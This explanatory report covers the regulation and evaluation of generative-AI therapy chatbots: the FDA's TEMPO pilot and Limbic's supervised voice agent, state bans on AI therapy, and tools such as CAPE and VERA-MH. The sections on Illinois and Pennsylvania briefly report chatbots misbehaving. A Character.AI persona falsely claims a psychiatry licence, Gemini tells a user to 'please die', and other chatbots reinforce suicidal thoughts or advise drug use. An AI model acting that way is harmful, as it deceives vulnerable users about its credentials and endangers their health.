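In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it. One proposal is to grade a device's risk on two scales, apparently how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Another is to test a device's competence, first on laboratory benchmarks and then with real users. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to *Early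 Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review.

The paper does not change any rules. On its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA took comments until 19 October. The telehealth lobby group ATA Action called for manufacturer accountability and change control plans in its reply, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*.

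The FDA was already making this trade in a pilot called TEMPO, short for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes. It works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays companies for improving patients' health instead of for each appointment. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that a company with an unauthorised device can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while the company treats ACCESS patients. The company collects data on how those patients do, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorisation later.

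To join the pilot, a company must submit data showing that its device is adequately safe and that there is a "reasonable expectation that the device could provide patient benefit". This standard is much weaker than a reasonable assurance that the device is effective. A promising early study could meet it, and the pilot exists partly to find out whether patients do benefit.

The FDA may also decide, company by company, to waive its rules on informed consent and ethics review, which normally protect people in clinical research. In return, the device must not present a potential for serious risk, and clinicians must supervise the patients' treatment. The FDA also suggests that companies report harms about every six months. A company cannot rely on the pilot to sell its device for treatment anywhere else.

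The FDA expects to take up to about ten manufacturers into its digital health pilot in each of four areas, one of which covers depression and anxiety. It named the first, the glucose monitor company Dexcom, in July 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). Limbic followed in August.

As an endorsement, a place in the TEMPO pilot is closest to conditional permission. Innolitics infers that the FDA considers the clinical evidence for Unpacked sufficient to put it on the market. That inference is fair only by the pilot's lower standard, and patients will probably take "selected by the FDA" to mean more than that.

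### How Unpacked works

Patients receive cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) from the voice agent in scheduled 20-minute telephone sessions and can also call at any hour to check in. They can use any phone, including a landline, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Clinicians employed by Limbic review the sessions and each patient's progress, receive safety alerts in real time, and can change the treatment or take it over.

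According to Innolitics, Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, as well as patients over 80 who show signs of frailty. These rules are sensible and fit the committee's advice to start with less severe illness. But they also exclude many of the people clinicians worry about most when they warn against ChatGPT, so good results from Unpacked will not show that AI therapy is safe for those people.

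The words still come from a general-purpose language model. Limbic surrounds it with other software, which it calls a cognitive layer, and each exchange goes through four steps:

1. The software screens what the patient has said for signs of danger. If it finds any, it routes the patient to a human.
2. Otherwise it estimates the patient's state of mind and chooses a technique, using a decision tree based on a CBT manual.
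3. It writes tightly limited instructions for the language model, which drafts a reply.
4. Further checks look for harmful content and for departures from the instructions before the patient hears the reply.

This is a much more controlled system than a chatbot that answers whatever a user types. The supervision is harder to judge, because neither Fierce Healthcare's article nor Limbic's press release, which City AM carried, gives the number of patients per clinician. Suppose a clinician has 100 patients, each with one session a week. Listening to every session would take

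100 × 20 minutes ≈ 33 hours

which is most of a working week. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the company is "less scale-limited by clinician supply", so its clinicians presumably rely on summaries and alerts for much of what they know. At the FDA's meeting, the committee member Omer Liran had asked how to stop companies from promising human oversight and then employing too few people to provide it. TEMPO's published terms require supervision but set no staffing ratio.

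Limbic's way of recruiting patients can also suggest a doctor's endorsement. Its advertisement *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO* is aimed at accountable care organisations, groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for the cost of their Medicare patients. Limbic offers to search the organisations' insurance claims for suitable people and "enroll them in your physician's name", with the physician's sign-off and a period in which patients can opt out. It also promises "no new work" for primary care doctors. Patients will naturally take an invitation in their doctor's name as the doctor's recommendation, though the doctor may have done little more than approve a list.

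Medicare pays Limbic only when patients' scores improve on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questionnaires. This gives Limbic a good reason to provide effective therapy. But Limbic also collects the scores, and it earns more if it enrols people who were likely to improve anyway.

### What an F1 score of 0.69 means

The clinicians' alerts are only as good as the software that detects danger. Limbic tested its risk detector on a set of 2,626 messages, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.69. This score combines two quantities. Recall is the share of risky messages that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct:

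F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector would score 1. But very different detectors can score 0.69:

| Recall | Precision | Missed, per 100 risky messages | False alarms over the same messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 5 | 80 |
| 69% | 69% | 31 | 31 |
| 55% | 93% | 45 | 4 |

A detector like the top row's would annoy clinicians with false alarms but miss few dangerous messages, while one like the bottom row's would miss almost half of the messages it should find. F1 weights missed warnings and false alarms equally, although they aren't equally bad in therapy. The FDA's committee had asked for the rate of missed dangers (1 minus recall), but Innolitics' account of the benchmarks does not include it.

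This score understates how well patients are protected. Someone in danger may mention it several times. A detector that misses 31% of such messages would miss three in a row about 3% of the time if the misses were independent (0.31³ ≈ 0.03), but the real rate is probably higher because a person who hints once is likely to keep hinting. Limbic also checks the model's replies, excludes people with suicidal thoughts at the start, and has clinicians who may notice what the software misses.

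### Limbic's study of 227 people

The best evidence for the layer comes from a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 227 participants had one live, unscripted session with a licensed CBT therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's layer. The participants had problems such as low mood, worry or low self-confidence, and none reported being at risk of harming themselves.

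Twenty-two clinicians trained in CBT then read the transcripts, without knowing who or what had conducted the session, and rated the therapist's competence on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. The models averaged 4.5 inside the layer and 3.2 without it, according to Innolitics. *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, a study of therapist training, gives the scale's usual pass mark in clinical trials as a total of 40 over 11 items. If 4.5 and 3.2 are averages per item, they correspond to totals of about 50 and 35, which would put the models well above the pass mark with the layer and below it without.

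The difference is large, and the design supports it well because people were randomly assigned to a system and both sides of the comparison used the same models. The clinicians may have guessed which transcripts came from a machine, but that would have done little to favour one AI system over the other.

The comparison with human therapists is weaker. The layered models also outscored them, and about three-quarters of the layered sessions passed a score that only the top tenth of human sessions reached. But there were only six therapists, and everyone communicated by text, according to the therapy company Emora Health. The text format put therapists who normally hear a client's voice at a disadvantage. Participants rated the layered models and the humans about equally.

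Even the difference between the two AI systems is limited evidence about safety. The scale measures how well a therapist conducts CBT, not whether the client recovers. A single session is too short for dependence or a delusion to develop. The study also excluded people at risk of self-harm, so it could not test how either system handles the highest-risk conversations.

The models were also out of date by the time the study appeared. Rollwage and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, but ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5 in 2025. Even without an outside layer, newer OpenAI models did far better than older ones in Moore and colleagues' tests on conversations with deluded users. The 1.3-point gap may therefore be smaller today. It could also be the same if newer models do better inside the layer too, but Innolitics points out that tight controls may stop a device from benefiting fully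 from a better underlying model.

Limbic has a stake in the result. Its team ran the study, and Harper is one of the nine authors. Randomisation and blinded raters protect against some kinds of bias, but the company chose the comparison, and independent researchers have not yet repeated the study.

### Competence and recovery

Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. Among those with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. This association could easily mislead, because the layer does most when a user works through a structured therapy session, and people well enough to do that may be more likely to recover whatever the software does. Some users were also seeing a human therapist in the NHS at the time.

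An earlier trial by the company, reported in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of the effect on symptoms. It randomised 540 adults with raised symptoms of anxiety or depression to use either Limbic's generative AI app or digital workbooks of CBT exercises. People used the app 2.4 times as often as the workbooks, and for longer, but over six weeks the company found it only "as safe and effective".

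This result is a reason for caution about the competence scores. Unlike the app in that trial, Unpacked has a voice, a schedule and a supervising clinician, and six weeks may be too short for extra practice to show a benefit. Still, the trial shows that people can find a system much more engaging than a workbook without improving more than people who use the workbook.

### Therabot and the people watching it

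Therabot, the purpose-built chatbot from Dartmouth College, has stronger evidence on symptoms. In the month-long trial of 210 people, it reduced symptoms more than a waiting list did. That comparison, which the FDA's committee considered less than ideal, cannot separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effect of having something to talk to.

Its developers had failed twice before. According to slides that the FDA published, Nicholas Jacobson's team first trained a model on posts from mental health forums, and it learned to imitate depressed people's language instead of offering treatment. They then tried transcripts of psychotherapy, which produced generic and unhelpful replies. The team got a chatbot it was willing to test only after experts wrote the training conversations. All three versions were purpose-built, so that label alone is little evidence of how safe a system is.

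Jacobson told the FDA's committee that staff monitored all messages in the trial in near real time and stepped in when necessary. This was the right way to treat the participants, but it means the trial only tested Therabot while it was supervised by staff. Without them, users might have been at greater risk.

### How much of the gap anyone has measured

Limbic's study shows that added controls can make a general-purpose model conduct a much better CBT session, at least for models of that generation and people in no immediate danger. The result held for all four models tested, so it is probably not due to one weak product.

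So far there is little sign of a difference between purpose-built chatbots and ChatGPT in their effect on symptoms. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, which compared a purpose-built chatbot directly with ChatGPT, depressive symptoms fell in both groups. Neither Therabot's trial nor Limbic's trial against workbooks included a ChatGPT group.

The claim that purpose-built systems cause less serious harm is still an assumption. It is a plausible one, because screening messages and putting a clinician on call ought to prevent some disasters. But measuring it would take an enormous trial. Suppose ChatGPT seriously harmed 2 in 1,000 users and a purpose-built system 1 in 1,000. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need

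*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.001 × 0.999) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500 people

Limbic's study was about a two-hundredth of the size of the two groups together.

TEMPO could eventually show how often harms occur among Unpacked's patients, if Limbic enrols enough of them and reports every harm. A comparable figure for ChatGPT will be harder to get, since no one counts harms among its users in the same way. Even with both figures, a simple comparison would unfairly favor Unpacked, because it turns away people with suicidal thoughts or psychosis and ChatGPT doesn't.

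A clinician with an eligible patient still has a good reason to prefer Unpacked to ChatGPT. With Unpacked, a licensed person is responsible for noticing if the patient gets worse and has the power to act. That reason depends much more on how many clinicians Limbic employs than on the difference between 4.5 and 3.2.

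## Illinois and the legal limits on AI therapy

A service like Unpacked would probably be illegal in Illinois, even with licensed clinicians supervising it. In August 2025 Illinois became one of the first states to ban AI therapy. Its law uses fines to enforce gatekeeping, a profession's control over which treatments and tools reach patients. Other states have since passed their own bans, and Pennsylvania has used a much older law against a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist.

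### What the Illinois law forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act also allows licensed professionals to use AI only for support tasks.

| Therapists may use AI to | Therapists may not let AI |
|---|---|
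| Schedule appointments and handle billing | Make therapeutic decisions independently |
| Keep records and write therapy notes | Communicate therapeutically with clients |
| Analyse anonymised data on clients' progress, subject to review | Produce treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved |
| Find outside resources and referrals | Detect emotions or mental states |

Therapists remain fully responsible for whatever the AI produces. They need the client's written consent before using AI with a recorded or transcribed session, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

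Much of what clinicians already do with ChatGPT seems to remain legal in Illinois. Four in ten of the AI users in Blease and colleagues' survey had used it for treatment planning, and an Illinois therapist can apparently do the same if they check and approve the plan.

Suggesting ChatGPT to a client is riskier. A therapist who tells a client with social anxiety to practise introductions with a chatbot, as in the American Psychological Association's example, may be letting AI communicate therapeutically with that client. The Act does not directly address this situation, but the therapist could argue that it defines therapeutic communication as happening in a "clinical or professional setting", and that a client's home is not one. The Act's list of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, so its limits on clinicians' use of AI do not seem to apply to psychiatrists.

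The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) enforces the Act. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. It does not appear to have announced any penalties yet.

### Whether the ban covers ChatGPT

The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. On the widest reading, "improve" would cover a chatbot that comforts someone after a break-up, and arguably wellness activities such as yoga classes.

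The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which campaigned for the Act, interprets it broadly. In its statement on the signing, NASW-IL (2025) told members that the Act covers chatbots that interact therapeutically with users by offering diagnosis, advice or emotional support. But the Act mentions emotional support only in its definition of therapeutic communication, which it uses to limit what licensed professionals do with AI. The ban on companies depends instead on the Act's definition of therapy.

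The Act also exempts self-help materials and educational resources that do not "purport to offer" therapy. It is unclear whether ChatGPT counts as such a resource, but the exemption suggests that lawmakers cared about what a product claims to be. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as therapy, so the ban probably does not cover it. If the ban were read broadly, a company could break the law whenever its chatbot responded kindly to a user in Illinois who mentioned feeling low.

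The case is clearer for custom chatbots that present themselves as therapists. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher, told the Daily Herald that people shouldn't be able to find a "licensed" therapy bot in ChatGPT's store. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wondered in the same article whether companies could comply simply by adding disclaimers.

The law has already affected at least one purpose-built product, although people in Illinois can still open ChatGPT. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reports that the maker of the chatbot Ash calls it the "first AI designed for therapy". Particle News' *Illinois launches complaint based enforcement of AI therapy ban* reports that Ash blocked users in Illinois until it was clearer how to comply.

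### The social workers' campaign

NASW-IL described the bill as the chapter's own initiative when the state senate passed it 56 to 0 in May 2025. The chapter also thanked the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois and the state's medical society for their support.

Its evidence was mostly individual cases. Its campaign alert, *Protect the Future of Mental Health*, cited a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after a chatbot reinforced his suicidal thoughts, and a reply in which Google's Gemini told a user to "please die." The alert presented both as failures of AI in mental health care, but Gemini is a general-purpose chatbot, and the Act probably does not cover such products.

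Another case seems to have changed in the retelling. Lloyd describes a simulated exchange in which a chatbot suggested that a fictional user recovering from methamphetamine addiction take "a small hit" to stay awake for work. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) also describes the former addict as fictional. In NASW-IL's statement, a chatbot told a journalist that it was acceptable to use the drug before driving a cab. All three probably describe the same exchange, and if so, no patient received the advice.

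NASW-IL added that such cases "are not isolated incidents" but gave no count or rate. The cases are a good reason to require companies that sell AI therapy to prove it is safe, but a weaker reason to ban it even for companies that prove it.

### Rhode Island's exceptions and Utah's disclosure rules

Five states passed laws restricting AI therapy chatbots in 2026, joining Illinois and Nevada, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Maine treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Colorado's ban took effect in August.

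Rhode Island's law took effect on 22 June, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). The House text of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) uses much of Illinois's wording but changes several important details.

| | Illinois | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|
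| What counts as therapy | Services to diagnose, treat or improve mental health | Services to diagnose or treat |
| AI communicating therapeutically with a therapist's own clients | Forbidden | Apparently allowed, with consent and oversight |
| What the therapist is responsible for | All interactions and outputs | Clinical judgement and oversight, but not the system's design or outputs |
| Tools the FDA has cleared | No exemption | Exempt |
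| Clients who use chatbots on their own initiative | Not mentioned | Therapists may discuss the use and give guidance |
| Fine for offering AI therapy | Up to $10,000 | None specified |

Rhode Island's version is more useful to a clinician whose patient already uses ChatGPT. It lets the clinician give advice but requires them to monitor the patient's safety and discuss the risks. The exemption for FDA-cleared tools has little effect for now, because the FDA has not authorised any generative AI product for mental health. But unlike the Illinois Act, it gives companies a reason to seek authorisation.

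Utah requires disclosures from suppliers of mental health chatbots rather than banning the products. The state passed the disclosure law in March 2025, according to HeplerBroom's *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*, and it also has privacy rules for these chatbots. Cooley's *AI chatbots medical claims draw regulatory scrutiny* (2026) describes an agreement between Utah and the maker of ElizaChat, a mental health app, under which the company follows agreed terms in return for some regulatory flexibility. Such an agreement could produce safety evidence if it required the company to count harms.

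All these laws face some uncertainty. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to develop a national AI policy, and the order provides for lawsuits against state laws that conflict with that policy. As Cooley points out, the order does not itself cancel any state law.

### Pennsylvania and the psychiatrist named Emilie

Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters and share them. An investigator for Pennsylvania searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the investigator told the chatbot about feeling sad, empty and tired, and it mentioned depression and offered an assessment. When asked further questions, it claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence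 number. By mid-April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

On 1 May Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, for practising medicine without a licence. The state asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the company's chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals. The Pennsylvania Medical Society backed the suit (PAMED, 2026). Doctors have an interest in protecting their title, and so do patients, who need to know whether they are talking to a doctor.

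Character.AI said that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*. A disclaimer may not be enough, because Cooley notes that merely claiming to be authorised to practise medicine can break Pennsylvania's law, and that a disclaimer can even be evidence that a company knew the rules. A bill passed by the New York Senate in May would stop chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine, according to the law firm Dechert.

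Pennsylvania's medical practice law expressly removes the need to prove injury, so the state's case over Emilie can succeed without any safety evidence. But a victory might change little for users if the same character could still discuss their depression without claiming to be a doctor.

No ruling in the case appears to have been published. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports. Two days later, a group of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, told the bankruptcy court their conditions for any buyer. These include removing characters that pose as therapists or doctors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but US law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulations, so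 Pennsylvania can probably continue its case.

### Are therapists protecting their trade?

Because therapists campaigned for a law that reserves therapy for licensed therapists, critics could accuse them of self-interest. The sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) offers a way to examine that charge. Abbott argues that professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to do certain work. Each claims that its knowledge equips it to diagnose and treat a problem better than its rivals, and presses that claim in the workplace, in public opinion and in law. The winner may keep the central work and leave routine tasks to a subordinate group. In one of Abbott's cases, psychiatrists and others in the United States took over the work of helping people with personal problems, which had belonged largely to the clergy.

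The Illinois Act fits this account well. It allows AI to be used for billing and notes but reserves diagnosis and treatment for licensed humans. IDFPR's announcement openly states that the law protects the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers, and NASW-IL called it "a win for our profession" as well as for clients. One version of the chapter's campaign alert was titled *Protect the Future of Social Work*. The Act also stops unlicensed people from offering therapy under another name, such as "coach". This removes human competitors and has nothing to do with AI, though it may protect some clients.

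However, Abbott's theory cannot show that the therapists are wrong, because it predicts that a profession will claim special competence whether or not it has any. A rule can also benefit both a profession and the people it serves, as a ban on unlicensed surgery does. A better test of the charge is whether the details of the Act match the risk to clients or the interests of therapists.

Some details count against the charge that the Act protects therapists from competition. It restricts therapists too, since the owner of a practice cannot save money by having AI run sessions. It does not restrict peer support or religious counselling, although both can compete with therapy. The ACLU, which supported the bill, has no stake in therapists' jobs. However, the Act provides no way for an AI product to be approved if it is shown to be safe, and Rhode Island's example shows that lawmakers could have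 included one. Such a route should appeal to a profession unless it wants to guard its jurisdiction. Concern for safety and a wish to protect the profession's jurisdiction were probably both motives in Illinois.

### Accountability and the chatbots that remain

The best defence of licensing is that it makes someone answerable. A client harmed by a therapist can complain to a board, which can take away the therapist's licence. That threat gives therapists a reason to be careful, even if no one has measured how often therapy goes wrong. Lloyd points out that a chatbot has no licensing board, code of ethics, supervisor or duty to protect.

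Companies can also be held accountable through product-liability suits. Steptoe counts a dozen over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental health harms, but those suits began after people had been harmed. Unpacked tries to bring professional accountability to AI by putting licensed clinicians in charge of it, yet the Illinois Act appears to forbid even that.

Critics of the ban doubt that it will keep people away from chatbots. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* makes this point and notes the shortage of therapists. If Ash's former users turn to ChatGPT, the law will have moved them from a product designed for therapy to a general-purpose chatbot.

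Whether that makes them less safe depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of the therapy app's users who come to harm because of it, *c* the corresponding share for ChatGPT, and *s* the share of the app's users who switch to ChatGPT after a ban. Chatbots then harm more of these people than before if

*s* × *c* > *a*, or *s* > *a* / *c*

If ChatGPT is twice as harmful as the app, the ban backfires once more than half of the users switch. If the two are equally harmful, the ban cannot backfire in this way, because *s* cannot exceed 1. The objection therefore holds only if purpose-built products are safer, which is plausible but has not been measured. The formula omits any benefit people got from the app and the benefit to those who find a therapist instead.

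Of the three numbers, *s* is the easiest to estimate. Researchers could ask Ash's former users in Illinois what they did next. They could also compare Illinois with similar states that have no ban, before and after August 2025, to see whether more people started using ChatGPT for mental health or seeing a therapist. They could repeat the comparison for the later bans in Maine, Colorado and Rhode Island. Statewide figures on suicide or hospital admissions would be much less useful, because therapy apps probably have too few users for even a large effect to show up.

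No such comparison appears to exist yet. The Illinois Act does not require one, and complaints to IDFPR cannot replace it, because a person harmed by ChatGPT has little reason to report a breach of a law that probably does not cover ChatGPT.

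## Checks proposed before a clinician recommends a chatbot

Clinicians who don't want to rely on their own impression of a chatbot can use one of several published checks. These range from a list of questions that a psychiatrist answers alone to an automated test with 200 simulated conversations. They can catch some unsafe products, but none measures how often patients are harmed. Clinicians could help find that out by asking patients about chatbots and recording the answers.

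### The App Evaluation Model

The American Psychiatric Association announced a checklist for health apps in 2016, six years before ChatGPT appeared. Even then the psychiatrist John Torous named apps' continual updates as a problem, as Psychiatric News reported in *APA to Provide Framework to Evaluate Mobile Health Apps* (2016). The checklist, set out in the American Psychiatric Association's *The App Evaluation Model*, has 37 questions in five steps:

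1. **Access and background (9 questions).** Who owns and funds the app, what does it cost, and has the developer updated it in the last 180 days?
2. **Privacy and security (9).** What data does the app collect, who receives them, and can it respond to safety concerns?
3. **Clinical foundation (7).** Is the content correct, and is there evidence of benefit?
4. **Usability (5).** Is the app easy to use, and does it suit this patient's needs?
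5. **Data integration (7).** Can the patient and clinician share the app's data and use them in treatment?

The order matters because a clinician who finds a serious privacy problem at step 2 can stop there. The association sets no pass mark. A clinician may use an app that meets few of the criteria or reject one that meets them all, since the right choice depends on the patient. Two careful clinicians can therefore reach opposite decisions, and the association gives no figure for how often this happens. *Actionable health app evaluation* (Lagan, Aquino and colleagues, 2020) aimed to make the model less subjective by turning it into objective metrics for a public database.

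Clinicians using the evaluation model have to take the developer's description of an app's security "at face value", but the association also tells them to download the app and see whether its content seems reasonable and harmless. Trying the app works fairly well when its content is fixed, because a clinician might see most of it in an hour, but an hour with a chatbot covers only a tiny sample of what it could write.

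The model also barely covers clinical harm. Only one of the 37 questions directly concerns an app's response to potential harms, and the association's eight-question short version leaves it out. Both versions count feedback from users as possible evidence of benefit. ChatGPT would easily meet that criterion because users rate chatbots' advice highly.

### ChatGPT as a worked example

The table takes ChatGPT through 11 of the questions, using OpenAI's public statements and the research on it.

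| Question (step) | Answer for ChatGPT | Publicly available? | Expires when the model changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? (1) | OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Does it claim to be medical? (1) | OpenAI does not sell it as a treatment | Yes | No, unless OpenAI changes its claims |
| Has it had an update in the last 180 days? (1) | Yes | Yes | No, each update renews it |
| Is there a clear privacy policy? (2) | Yes | Yes | No, unless the policy changes too |
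| Does it explain its security? (2) | Yes, but a clinician can't verify the explanation | Only OpenAI's account | Usually not |
| Can it respond to safety concerns? (2) | Partly. Testers have found improvements and failures | In part | Yes |
| Is the content correct? (3) | It depends on the question and its wording | Only by sampling replies | Yes |
| Is there evidence that it works? (3) | Little, though depressive symptoms fell among ChatGPT users in one trial | Yes | Yes, at least in part |
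| Does it have a clearly defined scope? (4) | No, people can ask it almost anything | Yes | No |
| Can a patient share the data? (5) | Yes, by showing the clinician the conversation | Yes | No |
| Does it improve the relationship between patient and clinician? (5) | Unknown | No | There is no answer yet |

A clinician who filled in the form in January could find in June that most of the answers, which mainly concern the company and its documents, were still right. The answers about what ChatGPT writes to a patient could be out of date, and those matter more for safety. Writing the date and the model's version next to each answer would at least show which ones to check again.

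When a clinician checks for updates, a recent one is a good sign for an ordinary app because it shows that the developer has not abandoned the product, but for ChatGPT it may mean that the published tests describe an older model.

Clinicians can follow these steps and reach different conclusions. A cautious clinician would probably stop at step 3, because ChatGPT has no clinical foundation for treating depression and little evidence to support that use. But an enthusiast could answer every question honestly and still recommend ChatGPT.

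### A framework for conversations

In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, Sobowale and Humphrey (2025) introduced CAPE, a framework designed specifically to check chatbots that imitate therapy. It has 34 items in eight sections. Most items are yes-or-no questions, and each section is scored separately from 0 to 1.

The rater tests the chatbot by playing a patient. The two characters are John, a student whose depression is returning after a break-up, and a woman with postpartum depression. The rater works the framework's questions into the conversation, for example by asking "Are you my friend?" The rater usually leaves any mention of suicide until last so that it doesn't influence the chatbot's other replies.

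In June 2024 Sobowale and Humphrey tested the four most popular therapy chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store. Members of the public had built all four on GPT-4o. Each evaluation took less than 40 minutes. The chatbots built rapport well, and all of them suggested contacting someone when the simulated patient expressed suicidal thoughts, though the raters often had to press them for details. None consistently recommended seeing a professional when the patient was too depressed to get out of bed. Two had "CBT" in their names but used no techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, and a rater who read only the product descriptions would have missed this.

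The two raters who tested CAPE agreed well. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 to 0.87 when both scored the same transcript and 0.69 to 0.82 when each held a separate conversation. But clinicians new to CAPE might agree less, because the raters had designed it themselves. The figures also come from only a handful of conversations.

A section score can also hide the most serious failure. In the monitoring and risk section, tracking a patient's progress counts as much as sending a suicidal patient to a human, so a chatbot that failed only the suicide item would still score 0.67. The published scores need checking too. One chatbot, which showed advertisements related to the conversation, has a privacy score of 0.83 in the results table, 0.17 in the text and 0.017 in the abstract. It failed one of six items, so 0.83 is correct, and 0.17 is probably its distance from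 a perfect score.

Professionals who play patients may also get better responses from a chatbot than real patients would, because they know how to talk to it. Parks and colleagues quote a patient who gets a lot out of therapy chatbots but credits this to knowing the right language to use. They want patients to help write the criteria and rate the conversations.

### An automated test for suicide risk

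VERA-MH replaces both the pretend patient and the human rater with language models. Spring Health, a mental health company, developed it and paid for its validation. The test covers only suicide risk so far, although the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) raises the possibility of later versions for psychosis or harm to others. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe three stages:

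1. One language model plays 100 fictional users, 90 of them at some risk of suicide. Each user has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns.
2. A second model judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions. These cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, directed the user to human care, was supportive and kept to appropriate limits.
3. The software calculates how often the chatbot followed best practice, fell somewhat short or showed "high potential for harm" in each of the five areas.

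Belli and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 this way for about $220 per company. At that price, a professional body could test a chatbot every week for about $11,000 a year. This is the most practical answer so far to the objection that products change faster than anyone can review them, but the models that play the user and the judge can also change without notice.

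*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an earlier version of the automated judge against six clinicians. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

These results are good, but all three clinicians gave the same rating only 75% of the time. In more than a quarter of disagreements between two clinicians, one had chosen "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The clinicians all worked for Spring Health and had trained together on its scoring guide. Clinicians seemed to agree much less in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, though the two studies used different statistics. Training probably explains part of the gap. Agreement on ratings also doesn't show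 that chatbots with better scores harm fewer people.

The judges missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' majority had put in the worst category. This weakens even a perfect result. Suppose a chatbot goes through all 180 conversations with at-risk users without a single "high potential for harm" rating, and the judge catches 80% of bad conversations. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad conversations is then

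3 / (0.8 × 180) ≈ 2.1%

The real bound is higher because conversations with the same fictional user are not independent. Of the roughly 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT each week, 2.1% would be about 25,000.

VERA-MH also leaves out parts of the real product. It examines only the text of the replies, so it would have missed the unreliable crisis banners in ChatGPT Health. Each test conversation starts with no memory of earlier ones. In the American Psychiatric Association's *What Psychiatrists Need to Know About AI with Dr. John Torous*, Torous describes Stanford research on conversations that preceded serious harm, in which the average chat log had more than 5,000 messages.

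Because the fictional users are public, a company could train its chatbot to do well with them, or run the test several times and publish the best result. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this risk when no independent party checks the settings. Everyone who wrote the validation study works for Spring Health and holds equity in it, and they warn against treating VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification.

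### Badges that companies pay for

APA Labs, part of the American Psychological Association's companion organisation, launched its digital badge in July 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *APA Labs Badge Program to Assess Digital Mental Health Tools* (2025). A public library of approved products followed in April 2026 with six tools, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *APA launches resource library for trusted digital mental health tools*.

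APA Labs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ's)* explains how a product earns a badge. A company pays a fee and submits documents such as its privacy policy, security tests and clinical studies. Evaluators from ORCHA, an organisation that reviews health apps, check the documents and try out the product, and an APA Labs panel reviews their work. The evaluation uses more than 450 criteria in six areas, including privacy and evidence. To earn a badge in an area, a product must meet 90% of the criteria that apply to it and all of the compulsory ones. Its overall badge (bronze, silver or gold) is the lowest of its six area badges.

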